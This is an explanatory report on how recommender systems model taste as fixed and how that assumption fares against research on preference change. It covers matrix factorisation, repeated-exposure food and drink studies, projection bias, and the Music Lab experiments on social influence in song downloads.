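# Changing preferences and the limits of recommenders that assume fixed tastes

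## How a recommender represents a person's taste

A recommender system is software that picks the items a particular person will probably want from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Netflix uses one to suggest films, and Amazon uses one to suggest products. Most systems build a description of the person from what they have liked or chosen before. But tastes can change. A listener can grow fond of a record on the tenth hearing, or tire of it. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have gathered evidence on how much tastes change, and it bears on whether a description built from the past keeps people from things they would have come to enjoy.

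A recommender can build the description in two broad ways. Content filtering starts from the attributes of the items. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, give the example of the Music Genome Project, behind the internet radio service Pandora, where a trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of users with similar records, so it needs no information about the content of the items. *GroupLens* (1994), an early system for finding worthwhile articles in internet discussion groups, relied on the heuristic that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Suppose Joe likes three films. The system looks for other users who liked the same three, finds that all of them also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, and puts that film at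 the top of Joe's list. The method's weakness is that it has no data on a new user or a new film.

A recommender's records include ratings, which users give deliberately as stars or a thumbs-up, and behavioural signals, such as purchases, clicks, searches and hours of viewing. Signals are plentiful because users leave them without trying, but they are harder to interpret. Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that they include little evidence of dislike. Someone who never played a film may hate that sort of film or may never have heard of it. Engineers handle this by labelling each item "probably likes" or "probably not interested" and giving each guess a confidence level, so that a series watched every week counts for more than a single click. A film with no recorded viewing is labelled "probably not interested" by default, with low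 confidence.

### The taste vector

Matrix factorisation is the form of collaborative filtering that Koren and colleagues describe in most detail, and it shows plainly what a machine-readable taste looks like. Picture a huge table with a row for each user and a column for each film, nearly all of it blank. The method fills the blanks by giving every user and every film a short list of numbers. The user's list is the taste vector: each number stands for how strongly the user likes some attribute. The film's list stands for how much of each attribute the film has. The predicted rating of item $i$ by user $u$ is

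$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + q_i \cdot p_u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ is the user's offset (some people rate harshly), $b_i$ is the film's offset (some films please nearly everyone), $p_u$ is the user's taste vector and $q_i$ is the film's vector. The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results.

Koren and colleagues work through the first three terms for Joe and *Titanic*. The average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, so the estimate is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. This doesn't yet account for Joe's taste in films. Invented numbers for two attributes, romance and spectacle, show how taste changes the estimate. If Joe dislikes romance and likes spectacle, with a taste vector of (−0.6, 0.5), and *Titanic* has the vector (1.0, 0.4), their dot product is (−0.6 × 1.0) +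 (0.5 × 0.4) = −0.4, and the prediction drops to 3.5.

In a real system, the software finds perhaps 20 to 100 attributes without anyone naming them, and some have no meaning that a person could put into words. It starts from rough values and adjusts them until its predictions come close to the known ratings. One common procedure goes through those ratings one at a time. Suppose Joe did watch *Titanic* and gave it 4.5. The prediction was a full star too low, so the procedure shifts his vector slightly in the direction of the film's vector. With a step size of 0.1, and the film's vector left unchanged, he moves from (−0.6, 0.5) to (−0.5, 0.54), and the prediction for *Titanic* rises from 3.5 to about 3.6. A penalty on large numbers keeps the vector from fitting the quirks in the data too closely. After many passes, the vector settles at the values that minimize the total squared error plus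 the penalty, across all the ratings from Joe and the other users.

### One vector for a whole history

The assumption of fixed taste enters in that last step, and it is easy to miss because it doesn't have to be stated. The sum of errors includes all of a user's ratings but not their dates, so a rating from six years ago carries the same weight in fitting the vector as one from last night.

Suppose a woman used to find crime dramas dreary and now loves them. Her baseline for these films, offsets included, is 3.5 stars. She gave five of them 2.5 stars some years ago and another five 4.5 this year. The single number for crime that best fits all ten ratings is zero, so the system predicts 3.5 for the next one, as if she were indifferent to the genre, though she never was. If she then watches ten more and gives each 4.5, the prediction rises only to 4.0, which is still half a star too low.

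A fixed profile is a stored description of a person's taste that the system treats as unchanging when it chooses what to show. The company may recompute the profile every night, but that only improves the estimate of a taste the model treats as constant. The model treats any disagreement between the person's old and new ratings as noise.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, judge that most models of this family assume fixed tastes, including the newer versions that replace the simple product with a neural network. They find the same assumption in the standard contextual bandits, which are algorithms that learn from the user's reaction after each recommendation. There are exceptions. Koren and colleagues go on to let the offsets and the taste vector vary with time, and other researchers model tastes that shift because of the recommendations.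 A fixed taste vector is still the natural starting point, and a reasonable one statistically, because most users rate only a small part of any catalogue and even one vector is a lot to estimate from thirty ratings.

### Mistakes that go uncorrected

If Joe has never seen *Titanic*, the system might predict that he would rate it 3.5 when he would actually give it 4.5. It has plenty of films with predicted ratings above 4, so it shows him those instead. Because he doesn't watch *Titanic*, the system gets no rating with which to correct his vector. If the system instead predicts 4.5 for a film that he would rate 3, it puts that film at the top of his list. He watches it and rates it 3, and the system lowers its estimate.

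A recommender's feedback is selective because the system has no data on how a user would react to items the user never tried. At the start, it may overestimate and underestimate the user's interest equally often, but overestimates get corrected when the user tries the item, while underestimates can last because the user may never try it. In *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, Koren and Bell note that the items people rate are not a random selection. They rightly treat this as useful information, since people's choices of what to watch and rate partly reflect their taste. But the same selection means that gaps in the record can do harm, because they fall mostly on items for which the system or the user already had low expectations.

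People make the same mistake without software. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) ran an online experiment in which 646 participants spent a small budget on bread and fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Bread was always available and was worth a known 65 points a unit. Each fruit had a true value between 50 and 80 points, but participants at first saw only a guess, which could be off by up to 25 points (49 in some groups). Buying one unit revealed the fruit's true value. A fruit worth 75 points with a guess of 55 looks worse than bread, so a participant who relies on the guess doesn't buy it and never learns that it is worth more.

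Participants experimented and learned most of the values, but they tried fewer new fruits as the rounds went on. They lost fewer points through ignorance over time, but the losses levelled off above zero, and they grew more pessimistic about the fruits. The experimenters had fixed the values in advance and no one tasted anything, so the result is about how people sample options, not how they enjoy them. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), by the same three economists, generalises the result. In it, a person's choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what they would like best.

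A recommender is in one respect better placed than a lone shopper, because it has other people's ratings and uses all of Joe's ratings to estimate the same vector. If he happens to enjoy another romance, his number for romance goes up, and so does the prediction for *Titanic*. Errors are therefore most likely to persist when they cover a whole region of the catalogue, where the system shows him nothing and he never looks for himself. The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing the user items outside his current profile. This lets the system learn about the user, or the user learn about the item, but the user will find some of these items dull.

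### Liking, choice, and two reasons a rating can rise

So far "taste" has covered several things that can change separately. Liking is how much a person enjoys an item, and choice is whether the person picks it. *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)* (Chapman and Gneezy, 2024) describes someone who goes to the gym for a while because of an incentive. By the end she knows where to park and when the pool is quiet, and she keeps going after the incentive stops. Going has become easier, but she may enjoy swimming no more than she did on the first day.

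A system that tracks only clicks would record a growing fondness for swimming. The gap between what users click on and what they value can be large, at least in theory. Lankireddy and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Kleinberg and co-authors in which a platform treats engagement as a stand-in for what users value, and its users get minimal value from it. Star ratings come closer to measuring liking, but they are still only users' reports of it.

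A person can appear to like something more than before for two reasons. One is preference discovery, which is learning through experience about a taste one already had. One of the three economists behind the fruit experiment thought she disliked celeriac until she tried it and found she liked it. On their account, she had always had the taste and had guessed wrong about it. The other is preference change, where the same thing gives more or less enjoyment than it used to. Many people find their first cup of black coffee unpleasantly bitter, and some of them come to love that bitterness. To check that a drinker really loves the taste and isn't just after the caffeine or the company, Chapman and Gneezy suggest asking whether they would happily drink good decaf with nobody watching.

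The line between discovering a taste and forming one is not sharp. Skiing frightens most beginners and delights many of them once they have some skill. Chapman and Gneezy count this as discovering a taste that was already there, but one could equally say that the lessons produced it. The distinction still matters for a recommender because the remedies differ. If the person has an undiscovered taste for something, the recommender's low estimate was wrong from the start, and one trial will reveal the error. If the taste has yet to form, the low estimate is correct today and a trial will confirm it. Only repeated exposure could change that, and the person would not enjoy the first several tries.

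### Stable tastes as a working assumption

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a well-known defence of treating tastes as constant, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that one should no more argue over tastes than over the Rocky Mountains, since both will be there next year and are the same to everyone. They also address the obvious counterexample that a person who hears more good music tends to want more of it.

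Stigler and Becker argue that people value musical appreciation, which a listener produces from listening time and a stock of skill they call consumption capital. Past listening adds to this stock. With a larger stock, each hour yields more appreciation, so a unit of appreciation takes less time, and the listener consumes more of it for the same reason that people buy more of a good when its price falls. In their account, how much the listener values appreciation relative to everything else never changes.

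An economist who can say "tastes changed" whenever behaviour is surprising can explain any behaviour without being able to predict it. Stigler and Becker complain of the "endless degrees of freedom" that shifting tastes provide. If economists assume that tastes are fixed, they have to look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly defined, and such explanations can turn out to be wrong. For instance, old people adapt less than the young to a new environment. Stigler and Becker attribute this to having fewer years left to benefit from new skills, rather than to different tastes. They admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its results.

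In Stigler and Becker's theory, the value of appreciation in general stays constant, but reactions to particular films and records are expected to change. A practised listener, for example, gets more out of a quartet than they did as a novice. A recommender's taste vector describes these reactions, so the theory does not support keeping it fixed. This report calls such shifts preference change, though economists may use another term. Stigler and Becker's caution about inferring changes in taste still applies to recommenders. A system that reads every odd rating as a new taste will mistake noise for preference change, since a user may give a film two stars only because of a bad day at work.

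### What would test the claim

The claim that a fixed profile can steer people away from things they would come to enjoy is true only if people can enjoy things their record suggests they won't like, and the recommender in practice keeps those things from them.

The best support for the first part would come from experiments that randomly assign people to encounter something they rated poorly, once or many times, then ask how much they enjoy it and compare their answers with those of a group that had no exposure. An increase in enjoyment that outlasts the experiment would be strong evidence. Clicks would be much weaker evidence, for the reason the swimmer example illustrates. Support for the second part would have to come from real recommenders, by showing that users rate some items highly once they see them, despite low predictions, and would not have found those items through friends or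 their own searches.

The claim would be weaker if people gave the same items similar ratings years apart after continued contact with them, or if repetition didn't make people like things they had disliked and only made them tire of things they liked. Evidence that people predict their own enjoyment well would also count against it, since they could then search for whatever the profile left out. Some apparent drift isn't a change in taste. Koren and colleagues mention users who now give three stars where they once gave four because they use the scale differently, and accounts that another member of the household has started using. Steady behaviour alone proves little either way, because, as Delaney and colleagues observe, someone who stops trying new things will look perfectly stable whether or not they know what they like.

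The claim could also be true but the effect too small to act on. If a user loves only one in twenty films with low predicted ratings, they have to sit through nineteen others to find it. Repeated exposure might also be enough by itself to make people like something. In that case, they "would come to enjoy" almost anything, and a rise in liking would not be enough to show that the old profile had served them badly.

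## The one-week yogurt experiment and other studies of repeated exposure

A direct way to find out whether a first reaction lasts is to repeat the experience. In *Predicting a changing taste*, Kahneman and Snell (1992) asked participants to predict how their liking for plain yogurt and short pieces of music would change, then had them eat the yogurt and listen to the music every day for a week. A pilot study used ice cream instead of yogurt.

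Kahneman and Snell distinguish three senses of utility. Decision utility is what a person's choices reveal, experienced utility is how much they like the thing, and predicted utility is a self-forecast of how much they will like it. The obvious way to learn whether someone will grow to like an item is to ask them, and the experiment tests whether their answer would be accurate enough to be useful to a recommender.

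People most often predicted that they would come to like the food less. *Wouldn't It Be Nice?* (Loewenstein and Schkade, 1997), a review of research on how people predict their own feelings, reports that this was right for ice cream. The yogurt eaters also expected to like the yogurt less, but over eight daily sessions they came to like it more, or at least to dislike it less.

Individual predictions were no more accurate. The correlation between the change a person predicted and the change they experienced was close to zero. If Ann expects to tire of the yogurt quickly and Ben expects to tire of it slowly, their predictions are little help in guessing whose liking will fall further, or whether either's will fall at all.

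Some of this could be noise. A measured change is the difference between two ratings, and both ratings move with mood and appetite. If noise made up half the variation in measured change and a fifth of the variation in the predictions, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.32. So noise could hide a weak ability to forecast, but not a strong one. Predicting can also distort the later ratings. Loewenstein and Schkade point out that people may live up to their predictions, or repeat them to save the effort of examining how they feel. Both would have raised the correlation, although disappointed expectations could have lowered it.

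Kahneman and Snell also found that tastes were substantially stable, though people differed widely in how much, and even in which direction, their tastes changed. Loewenstein and Schkade, describing the same experiment, write that feelings changed substantially. Both can be true, because a man who finds the yogurt unpleasant on the first day may find it noticeably less unpleasant by the last and still like it less than most of the other participants do. His first reaction then predicts his final one fairly well, and his own forecast adds nothing to that prediction.

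*Self-prediction of hedonic trajectories for repeated use of body products and foods* (2006), by Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Karlene Hanko, reports that parents were no better than their children at predicting how their own liking would change. Twenty undergraduates and 20 of their parents tried two foods and two body products, all fairly unfamiliar, for eight days. On the first day they rated each product and predicted their rating after seven daily uses. Their liking changed more than they had predicted. Rozin had expected the parents, who had 20 to 39 more years of experience with their own tastes, to do better. In *Paul Rozin* (2009), a short piece for the British Psychological Society, he compares this result with his own habit of taking home a pile of work every night. After more than 50 years of almost never getting through half of it, he still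 expects to finish most of it.

People who predicted well for one product did not reliably predict well for another, but a study of forty people would miss a correlation of 0.3 about half the time. The students and parents expected too little change, whereas the yogurt eaters expected a change but got its direction wrong.

### Five ways liking develops

If half the people who repeatedly taste a drink grow fond of it and half grow tired of it, the average rating can hide both changes. Dalenberg, Nanetti and colleagues therefore examined each pair of person and drink separately in *Dealing with Consumer Differences in Liking during Repeated Exposure to Food* (2014). Their 45 participants, all male university students, tasted a set of drinks on six consecutive days and rated each from 1 (not at all pleasant) to 7 (extremely pleasant). One group had six milk-based drinks designed for underfed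 patients, and the other had eight drinks from Dutch supermarkets. This gave 316 pairs, which a clustering program sorted into groups with similar ratings over the six days.

| Pattern | Approximate starting rating | Change per day | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike that lasts | 1.5 | no clear change | 26 |
| Dislike that fades | 2.8 | +0.34 | 36 |
| Mild dislike that deepens | 3.6 | −0.12 | 60 |
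| Liking that fades | 5.2 | −0.11 | 90 |
| Strong liking that lasts | 5.9 | no clear change | 104 |

Liking rose in 36 pairs by about 1.7 points from the first day to the last, from dislike to slightly above the middle of the scale. These pairs make up 11% of the total and about 30% of the pairs in the groups that started below the middle. They came from 27 participants, and the same student could warm to one drink and tire of another, so the results don't divide people neatly into those who warm to things and those who don't.

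Dalenberg and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation among the 316 records reflected how much people liked a drink overall, and 7% reflected whether their liking was rising or falling. A fixed profile would therefore describe these drinkers quite well, at least over six days.

Dalenberg and colleagues repeated the analysis on another team's data, in which 53 people ate four snacks over five days. Liking again rose in one group of person-snack pairs where the person disliked the snack at first. Their ratings started at about 2.6 on a ten-centimetre line and rose by only a quarter of a point a day, so by the end these people disliked the snack less but still didn't enjoy it.

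The 11% is a rough figure, and part of the result comes from the method. The researchers chose five groups partly because they expected change over time and fewer groups showed none. The program also formed the groups from the same ratings used to show the trends, so it would have grouped together records that rose by chance. The significance tests on the trends don't allow for this. The study also had no comparison group that rated the drinks on the first and last days but skipped the days between, which would have shown how much of the change came from drinking them.

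### Familiarity and boredom

The exposure effect is a rise in liking caused by repeated contact with something. The standard reference is a 1968 paper by the psychologist Robert Zajonc. *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* claims that contact is enough by itself to cause this rise. Satiation is a fall in liking caused by repetition, and it is often temporary. After the same sort of daily routine, the yogurt eaters showed the exposure effect and the ice cream eaters showed satiation.

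In the earlier food studies that Dalenberg and colleagues review, repeated exposure increased liking mostly for new foods that people at first disliked or had no strong feelings about. Liking for foods that people enjoyed from the start, such as chocolate, soups and juices, tended to hold steady or fall. One explanation is that people are wary of unfamiliar food at first and become less so as they eat it. That would increase liking for the plain yogurt but not for the ice cream, which is already familiar.

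The scale explains some of the pattern. Someone who gives a 7 on the first day can only go down, and a person whose bad morning led them to give a 2 will probably give a higher rating the next day, whatever the drink is like. If a study selects foods that people rated low at first, this effect alone may account for any rise in liking it reports.

The spacing between exposures also matters. *Is variety the spice of life* is subtitled "it all depends on the rate of consumption". Epstein and colleagues (2011) served people the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks and found no satiation, presumably because a week was long enough for the appetite to recover. But recovery isn't certain. Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009) played people the chorus of their favourite song 20 times, and three weeks later the listeners had recovered little of their enjoyment.

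A person may also tire of something without consuming less of it. In *Effects of repeat consumption on pleasantness, preference and intake*, participants ate chocolate or french fries repeatedly, and only the chocolate became less pleasant. They ranked chocolate lower after a run of sweet snacks and ate it less often at home. But in the laboratory, where they could eat as much as they liked, they kept eating the same amount. A recommender using only data on how much they ate in the laboratory would have missed the satiation.

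### Why people misjudge their future tastes

According to *Predicting Hunger*, the easiest way to predict what you will want later is to take what you want now and adjust it for anything you expect to change. This works when tastes are stable, but when they change, people tend to adjust too little. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) call this projection bias, meaning that people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. A familiar example is shopping for groceries on an empty stomach.

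Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, put a number on the error. They relied on the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. In one of their experiments, with 106 executive-education students at Northwestern University, students who had just received a mug wanted an average of $5.96 to give it up. Students without a mug valued it at $4.05. Others knew only that they had a 50% chance of getting one, and named the price they would want if they did. Their average was $4.16. Loewenstein and Adler measure the bias as

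$$\beta = \frac{s - s'}{s - c}$$

where $s$ is the owners' selling price, $s'$ is the price people set before they know whether they will own the mug, and $c$ is the value to people without one. A person who foresees the whole effect of ownership scores 0, and a person who foresees none of it scores 1. Here the result is (5.96 − 4.16) / (5.96 − 4.05), or 0.94.

The students failed to foresee a change only minutes away. But a selling price measures reluctance to part with a mug, which may not be the same as liking it. Loewenstein and Adler mention an unpublished experiment in which new owners ranked their object no higher among other objects than they had before owning it, and grew attached to it only when faced with a trade. The mug experiment is therefore good evidence of projection but weaker evidence about enjoyment.

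Projection alone can't explain the yogurt predictions. A person who only projected present feelings would have predicted no change, but the most common prediction was a decline. People seem to believe that repetition is boring and to apply that belief too widely. Simonson (1990) found a similar pattern when he offered students a snack at each of three class meetings. Students who picked all their snacks at the first meeting chose much more variety than students who picked one each time. In follow-up experiments by Read and Loewenstein (1995), those who had chosen ahead regretted the variety. Similarly, a shopper whose favourite yogurt is strawberry might buy some vanilla to break up the week and have the vanilla left over at the weekend.

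Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) extended the question to whole decades in *The End of History Illusion*. People of all ages reported that their tastes, among other things, had changed a good deal over the past ten years, but they expected much less change over the next ten. Much of the evidence compares different people, matching the changes that 30-year-olds predict against those that 40-year-olds remember. Loewenstein and Schkade had noted in 1997 that the two groups in such designs are hard to match and that memories of past feelings are unreliable.

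If people exaggerate how much they have changed, the mistake may be in their memories and not in their forecasts. But Loewenstein and Adler cite studies in which people remembered their old attitudes as closer to their present ones than they really were, which would make the reported change too small and the illusion larger than it appears. People may also forecast little change without underestimating how much their tastes will change. A woman may be fairly sure that she will have a different favourite band in ten years, but since she can't know which, her present favourite may still be her best single guess.

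The yogurt experiment avoids the problem of memory, because the same person makes the prediction and later reports the feeling. But it covers only a week, and Loewenstein and Schkade think the great majority of people's predictions about their feelings are reasonably accurate. Delaney and colleagues cite an earlier observation by Kahneman and Snell that people predict fairly well when the experience is familiar and immediate. The experience of an item outside a user's profile is usually neither familiar nor immediate.

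### Discovering a taste that was there already

The yogurt results could also come from preference discovery. Perhaps Ann's taste for plain yogurt is fixed, but she misjudged it at the first spoonful because she expected something sweeter, and the later servings only corrected that mistake.

On this account, we should expect the near-zero correlation. If Ann's first estimate already uses everything she knows about herself, she can't tell whether it is too high or too low, or she would have revised it. She couldn't predict her later corrections even if she were an excellent judge of her own mind. The yogurt eaters' common prediction of a decline would still be a mistake, because it was definite and wrong.

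The fruit-buying experiment by Delaney and colleagues shows what happens when tastes are fixed and people must learn them. By the last of 20 rounds, participants' estimates of the fruits' values were only about 2 points too low on average, but about 15 points too low for fruits they had never tried. About 42% of these participants had not yet tried every fruit worth more than bread, and most had stopped looking, with 86% trying nothing new in the last three rounds.

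In the final round, they earned 95% of what they could have earned with full knowledge, but the design limited how much anyone could lose. Bread was worth 65 points and no fruit was worth more than 80, so even someone who bought only bread would have earned at least 81%. The same reluctance to experiment would lead to larger losses where the best untried item is far better than the usual one.

Discovering a taste and changing it should produce different patterns in ratings over time. If people are correcting a first impression, their ratings should move early and then settle, and a month without yogurt shouldn't undo the correction. If repetition itself creates the liking, the liking should keep growing with more repetition, at least until satiation sets in. In some of the groups that Dalenberg and colleagues identified, ratings were still moving markedly between the third and fourth days,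 which seems slow for a simple correction. But Delaney and colleagues allow that people need longer to learn the value of some goods than others, and yogurt might take a week, so a week of ratings can't show which explanation is right.

### Treating a first reaction as final

A system that drops an item after one bad rating will lose some items the user would have come to like, whether by discovery or by change. By a rough estimate from the drinks data, a service that withdrew every drink in the groups that started below the middle of the scale would be right in 86 of the 122 pairs, where the dislike lasted or deepened, and wrong in the 36 where it faded. To reach those 36 by continuing for the other five days, it would also have to serve about 430 drinks to people whose dislike did not fade, and few services have users patient enough for that.

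A service could do better by withdrawing only the drinks that people strongly disliked, because strong dislike hardly changed. That would leave 96 pairs, and liking rose in 36 of them. In practice, the first ratings of these groups overlap, so no service could separate them so cleanly. Asking users which drinks they expect to come to like would not help much if Kahneman and Snell are right, though people may make better predictions about films, which they often know a lot about beforehand.

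A single rating is a weak measure of even a stable taste. Dalenberg and colleagues recommend at least four days of testing before drawing conclusions about future liking. In the same spirit, a recommender could treat a first rating as one uncertain observation and offer a mildly disliked item again after a gap. It should be just as cautious about early enthusiasm, since liking faded in 90 of the 194 pairs with a favorable first rating.

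Applying these results to a catalogue of films requires assuming that exposure to one item changes how much people like similar items. The participants had the same yogurt or the same drink each time, but someone who disliked a crime drama is unlikely to watch it again, and the next crime drama is a different item. Some researchers include an effect of exposure across similar items in their models of recommenders, but these studies don't provide evidence for it. Songs are a closer match because people hear the same recording many times. However, the participants had agreed to come back every day, whereas a listener who dislikes a song can skip it.

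## The Music Lab experiments on social influence

People usually have some idea of what others think of a song before they choose it, because shops and streaming services display charts and play counts. If these displays affect what people pick, a recommender's records reflect other people's choices as well as the user's own taste. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can repeat a hit song's release to see whether it would become a hit again.

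In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market several times in parallel. Their website, Music Lab, offered free downloads of 48 songs by obscure bands to 14,341 participants, most of them from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults. A college radio DJ and a music editor checked the list and recognised none of the bands or songs.

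Each participant saw a menu of all 48 songs. Participants who clicked on a title heard the song, rated it from one star ("I hate it") to five ("I love it"), and then decided whether to download it. About a fifth of the participants chose independently, seeing only the names of the bands and songs. The site assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

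The researchers ran the whole design twice. In experiment 1, the menu was a grid of 16 rows and three columns, with the songs in a random order for each participant. In experiment 2, the menu was a single column. Participants in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top, while those choosing independently saw the songs in random order.

### Inequality and unpredictability

A song's market share, $m_i$, is its downloads divided by all downloads in the same world. Salganik and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which compares the shares of every pair of songs:

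$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |m_i - m_j|}{2S\sum_{k} m_k}$$

Here $S$ is the number of songs. $G$ is 0 if all 48 songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them.

A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its share of downloads between pairs of worlds. If a song takes 1% of downloads in one world, 2% in a second and 6% in a third, the differences are 1, 4 and 5 percentage points, and its unpredictability is about 3.3 points. With eight worlds there are 28 pairs, and the overall figure is the average for all 48 songs. To calculate unpredictability for the independent participants, the researchers split the group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

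Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the values from the original data.

| | Gini, counts hidden | Gini, counts shown | Unpredictability, counts hidden | Unpredictability, counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (random grid) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Experiment 2 (ranked list) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

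The average song has a share of about 2.1%, so a typical gap of 1.3 points between two worlds is large. With roughly a thousand downloads spread over 48 songs, chance alone would produce a gap of about half a point, which is close to the gap among the independent participants. The rest of the gap in the eight worlds comes from people responding to what earlier participants did.

The songs themselves still affected how well they did. Salganik and colleagues measure a song's quality by its share among independent participants, so "quality" here means only popularity with this audience when people choose alone. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

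Both effects were larger in experiment 2, but the two experiments differed in layout and recruitment as well as ranking. Women made up 36% of participants in experiment 1 and 74% in experiment 2, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that the change in recruitment had much effect. The comparison within each experiment is safer because the site decided at random who saw the counts. But in experiment 2, a popular song had both a high count and a place near the top of the screen, so its advantage reflects both. Krumme and colleagues found that even when songs were in random order, people clicked more often on those near the top of the column.

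### Which songs people tried

A download requires two decisions, since a person has to play a song before deciding whether to keep it. Krumme and colleagues argue that the counts affected only the choice of what to play. In their model, the chance that the next song played is song $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{V_i(\alpha A_i + D_i)}{\sum_j V_j(\alpha A_j + D_j)}$$

where $V_i$ is the visibility of the song's place on the screen, $A_i$ is the appeal of its title to someone who hasn't heard it, and $D_i$ is its downloads so far. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the title against the downloads. Once someone plays the song, the chance that they download it is a fixed number for that song, whatever the count.

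Suppose two equally visible songs each have an appeal of 0.02, but one has 20 downloads and the other has 5. With $\alpha$ at 200, the value that best fits experiment 2, their weights are 4 + 20 = 24 and 4 + 5 = 9, so people are about 2.7 times as likely to play the first. With $\alpha$ at 900, as in experiment 1, they are only about 1.7 times as likely to. In both cases, the first song then collects more downloads, which attract more listeners. Simulations with this model came close to the real inequality and unpredictability in both experiments.

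The totals in the original data also fit this account. In experiment 1, participants downloaded 30% of the songs they played if they saw counts and 29% if they didn't. In experiment 2, the figures were 40% and 39%. However, these totals would look the same if high counts made people keener on popular songs and low counts put them off unpopular ones by an equal amount. Krumme and colleagues also show that songs with attractive titles were no more likely to be downloaded once played, but that evidence comes from participants who saw no counts, so it makes their account plausible without testing it directly.

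If they are right, Music Lab is evidence that people's reactions to songs are fairly stable, while the songs they encounter vary greatly. A song that failed in one world would have pleased about the same proportion of listeners there as in the world where it was a hit, but fewer people played it. This supports the idea that people miss things they would enjoy. It does not show that a personal profile is to blame, because everyone in a world saw the same counts and could click on any of the 48 songs.

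Following the crowd can also help people. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who picks a busy restaurant because the queue suggests good food. Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of experiment 2 to 100,000 plays, and downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 plays as listeners found better songs. But the worlds never converged, and the average gap between them was still 0.83 points, whereas without download counts it fell almost to zero. In the same kind of model, *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* finds that showing counts always increases expected downloads if the site orders the songs to maximise them. The harm from social influence therefore depends partly on how a service orders its songs.

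### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts tested the effects of false popularity in a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. They let songs build up real download counts, then reversed the counts so that the most popular song had the count of the least popular, the second most popular had that of the second least popular, and so on. Later participants saw the false counts, and their own downloads added to those counts.

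Most songs that the swap had promoted kept attracting downloads, and most that it had demoted stayed neglected. But the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity, so the inverted order did not become permanent for the market as a whole. The two-step model suggests that few people play a song with a low download count, but if the song is good enough, an unusually large share of them download it, and its count slowly recovers. A merely decent song is not downloaded by enough of its listeners to make up for those it lost.

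The inversion also led participants to download fewer songs overall, and popularity matched their independent preferences less closely. The drop in downloads makes more sense if people followed the chart to songs they didn't much want, and so didn't download them, than if the counts had simply made them like whatever was on top.

### Whether private liking moves too

Both experiments show that high counts influenced which songs people chose, but neither can show whether they made anyone enjoy a song more in a lasting way. Each person took part only once, so nobody rated the same song again later, and in the 2006 experiments the median participant played only one song. Downloads did reflect liking at the time, because songs with higher average star ratings were much more likely to be downloaded once played, with a correlation of 0.87. But someone can like a song on first hearing without their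 tastes having changed.

Testing whether a person's liking has changed requires at least two ratings from that person, with exposure to other people's opinions in between. Even then, the person may change the rating only to fit in. Making the ratings anonymous doesn't rule this out. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011), in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, cite an analysis of nearly 100 studies in which people conformed as much when they answered anonymously as when they answered in public.

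Zaki and colleagues therefore looked for signs of liking in the brain. Fourteen men rated the attractiveness of 180 women's faces on a seven-point scale. After most of the ratings, they saw what they were told was the average rating from several hundred other young men. A program had actually generated these averages, setting some equal to the participant's own rating and others two or three points higher or lower. About half an hour later, the men rated all the faces again in a brain scanner, without seeing the averages.

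Among faces that had started with similar ratings, ratings rose by an average of 0.10 points when the supposed peers had rated a face higher, and fell by 0.33 when they had rated it lower. The gap of 0.43 points is a medium-sized effect by the usual standard ($d$ = 0.62). Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, two brain regions that respond to rewards, was also higher for the faces that peers had supposedly preferred. The same regions responded when the men won small sums of money in a separate game. Zaki and colleagues conclude that the men had privately accepted the group's view.

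That conclusion needs some caution because the sample was very small and activity in a reward region is an indirect measure of how much someone likes a face. Klucharev and co-workers had shown earlier that agreeing with other people can itself activate the nucleus accumbens, so some of the response may have come from remembering that others approved. Most of the shift was also downward. The rise was a tenth of a point, which is small for a recommender meant to use praise from others to help a user come to like something.

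Results for music are mixed. Zaki and colleagues describe an experiment by Berns and co-workers in which adolescents moved their ratings of song clips towards the songs' popularity. The brain's reward regions showed no matching change, but activity increased in areas that the experimenters associated with anxiety about rejection. The adolescents gave their second rating within seconds of the first, which may have made the pressure to conform more obvious. By contrast, in *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010) scanned 28 adults who learned what two "expert" reviewers thought of pieces of music. The reviewers' influence on how much a person valued a piece was associated with the response of a reward region when the person received a token for that piece.

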